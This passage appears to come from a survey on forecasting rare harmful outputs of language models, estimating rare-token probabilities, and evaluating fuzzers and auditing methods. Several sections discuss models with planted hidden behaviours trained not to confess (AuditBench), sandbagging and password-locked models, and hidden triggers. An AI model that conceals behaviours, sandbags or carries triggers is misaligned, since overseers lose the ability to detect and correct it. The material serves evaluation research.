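| How rare the query is | Its elicitation probability | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
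| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

Each exponent is two thirds of the one above it. No query in the test is at all likely to produce the behaviour, but the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that produces it in about 1 of every 60 answers. The actual method takes logarithms twice, fits a straight line to the ten highest values, and extends the line.

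Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, and the simpler method made them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

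A more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked each answer for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

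The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so another sample of the same size can give a different answer. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, while widely used models receive billions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and left open what happens when users change. The method is poorly suited to a password-locked model. Without the password, the ten highest values reflect ordinary differences between prompts, so a line through them would not predict the jump that the password causes.

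### Estimating a rare output from the inside

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem whose answers they could check exactly. They took language models with one, two and four layers, defined eight sources of random prompts, such as strings of English words, and asked how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token. By running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each source, they found tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods were allowed only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually miss these tokens.

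Importance sampling tests inputs that make a rare event more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a model produces the token on every prompt containing a certain word and on no others, and that word occurs in one prompt in a million. The tester can put the word in half of the prompts and count each hit as 1/500,000 of a hit. On average, this gives the true rate of one in a million. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods use gradients to find which words to favour, much as an analyst would when building an input to excite a neuron.

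Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability that a model produces a given token without finding a prompt that makes it do so. The best version splits the final activations for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

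Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling depends on a search for inputs that produce the output in question, and that search may fail. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it's easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. A well-hidden trigger in a model might be similarly hard to find.

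Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, cast doubt on the ranking. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring can't handle. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates on the same models and prompts. They also tried a new method that splits a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a chance of one in a million can be split into six successive chances of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them.

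The new method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, extrapolation did best because it tended to overestimate. Someone looking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that errs in that direction.

All of this concerns single tokens, and Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out a token that caused trouble. Later work has moved towards longer behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. It steers a model's activations until the model readily produces harmful text, then corrects for the steering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) objects that such methods cause many failures on purpose, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. It proposes training models so that a small sample is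 enough to forecast their worst cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates average outputs without running any samples, though it works on simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### Judging the methods themselves

Testers who rely on a method because of its past results need to know how reliable those results are. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. They then ran their own experiments and showed that such problems can lead to wrong conclusions about which fuzzer is better.

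Comparing fuzzers is difficult largely because one can beat another in a single run by luck. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) summarises the recommendations of Klees and colleagues as 30 runs of 24 hours for each fuzzer, a test of statistical significance and a measure of the size of the difference. For two fuzzers and ten programs, that comes to 600 days of computing. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023, found a "surprising disregard" for the existing guidelines on statistics.

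Coverage is easy to measure, but it is a proxy for the number of bugs found, which is what testers care about. Counting crashes is unreliable because one bug can cause many crashes. The best way to measure bug-finding is to use programs with known bugs, and *Magma* (2020) presents such a benchmark. According to *Magma*, the programs from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge also contain bugs varied enough to test how well a fuzzer detects faults.

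Comparisons of symbolic execution engines are in a worse state. In *Find your Path*, a set of slides about work in progress, de Ruck reports that there is no uniform benchmark, measure or method for comparing the rules that choose which path to explore next. Researchers test on everyday Unix commands or collections of artificial bugs, and count coverage or vulnerabilities. Each rule is also usually built into its own engine, so a better result may be due to the rest of the engine. De Ruck plans to rebuild the main rules in one engine and run them on the same programs.

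### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

When the answers are known, it is usually because somebody planted the bug or the behaviour. Any estimate of how many natural flaws remain then depends on how similar they are to the planted ones. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams found 77% of the planted flaws and 18 others that nobody had planted. If natural flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, there would have been about 23, and about five would remain. If they were half as easy to find, there would have been about 47, and about 29 would remain. The results don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

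Putting old, repaired bugs back into a current program provides natural bugs that testers already know about. But somebody has found all of these bugs before, and the ones a tester worries about may be harder to find.

The same question arises with models that have planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, each in several ways. Some models learned a behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, by one of two methods. An investigating agent examined each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

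The planting method made a big difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. A tool that has another language model write openings for the target to continue as plain text reached 86.6% on the first group. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark containing only the first group would have made that tool look like a nearly complete solution.

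Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of model is closest to a future model with a natural problem. They suspect that their models are easier to audit than natural cases, because narrow extra training tends to change a small, readable part of the network. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether their sandbagging models were easier or harder to catch than natural ones. AuditBench contains no models without a hidden problem, so its success rates don't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag one.

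Planted cases are more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. A method that misses a planted behaviour of the kind it is meant to find will probably miss subtler ones. A method that finds most planted behaviours has passed a necessary test, but its success rate may not hold for behaviours that arose in other ways.

### What to state before claiming an absence

A report that says a program has no serious flaw, or that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour, should give the reader the following.

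1. What counted as a failure, what detected it, and which failures the detector would miss.
2. Where the test inputs came from, how they differ from real use, and whether the program or model could have recognised the test.
3. How many tests were independent, how many answers the tester sampled per prompt, and whether the tester chose the stopping point in advance.
4. The highest failure rate that the results still allow, and the number of failures this would mean at the expected scale of use.
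5. For a search, how often it was still finding new behaviour when it stopped.
6. For a proof, the exact range of inputs it covers, any simplified models of the surroundings, and whether the calculation allowed for rounding errors.
7. How many known cases the same method found under the same conditions, how somebody planted them, and how often it raised a false alarm on a clean program or model.
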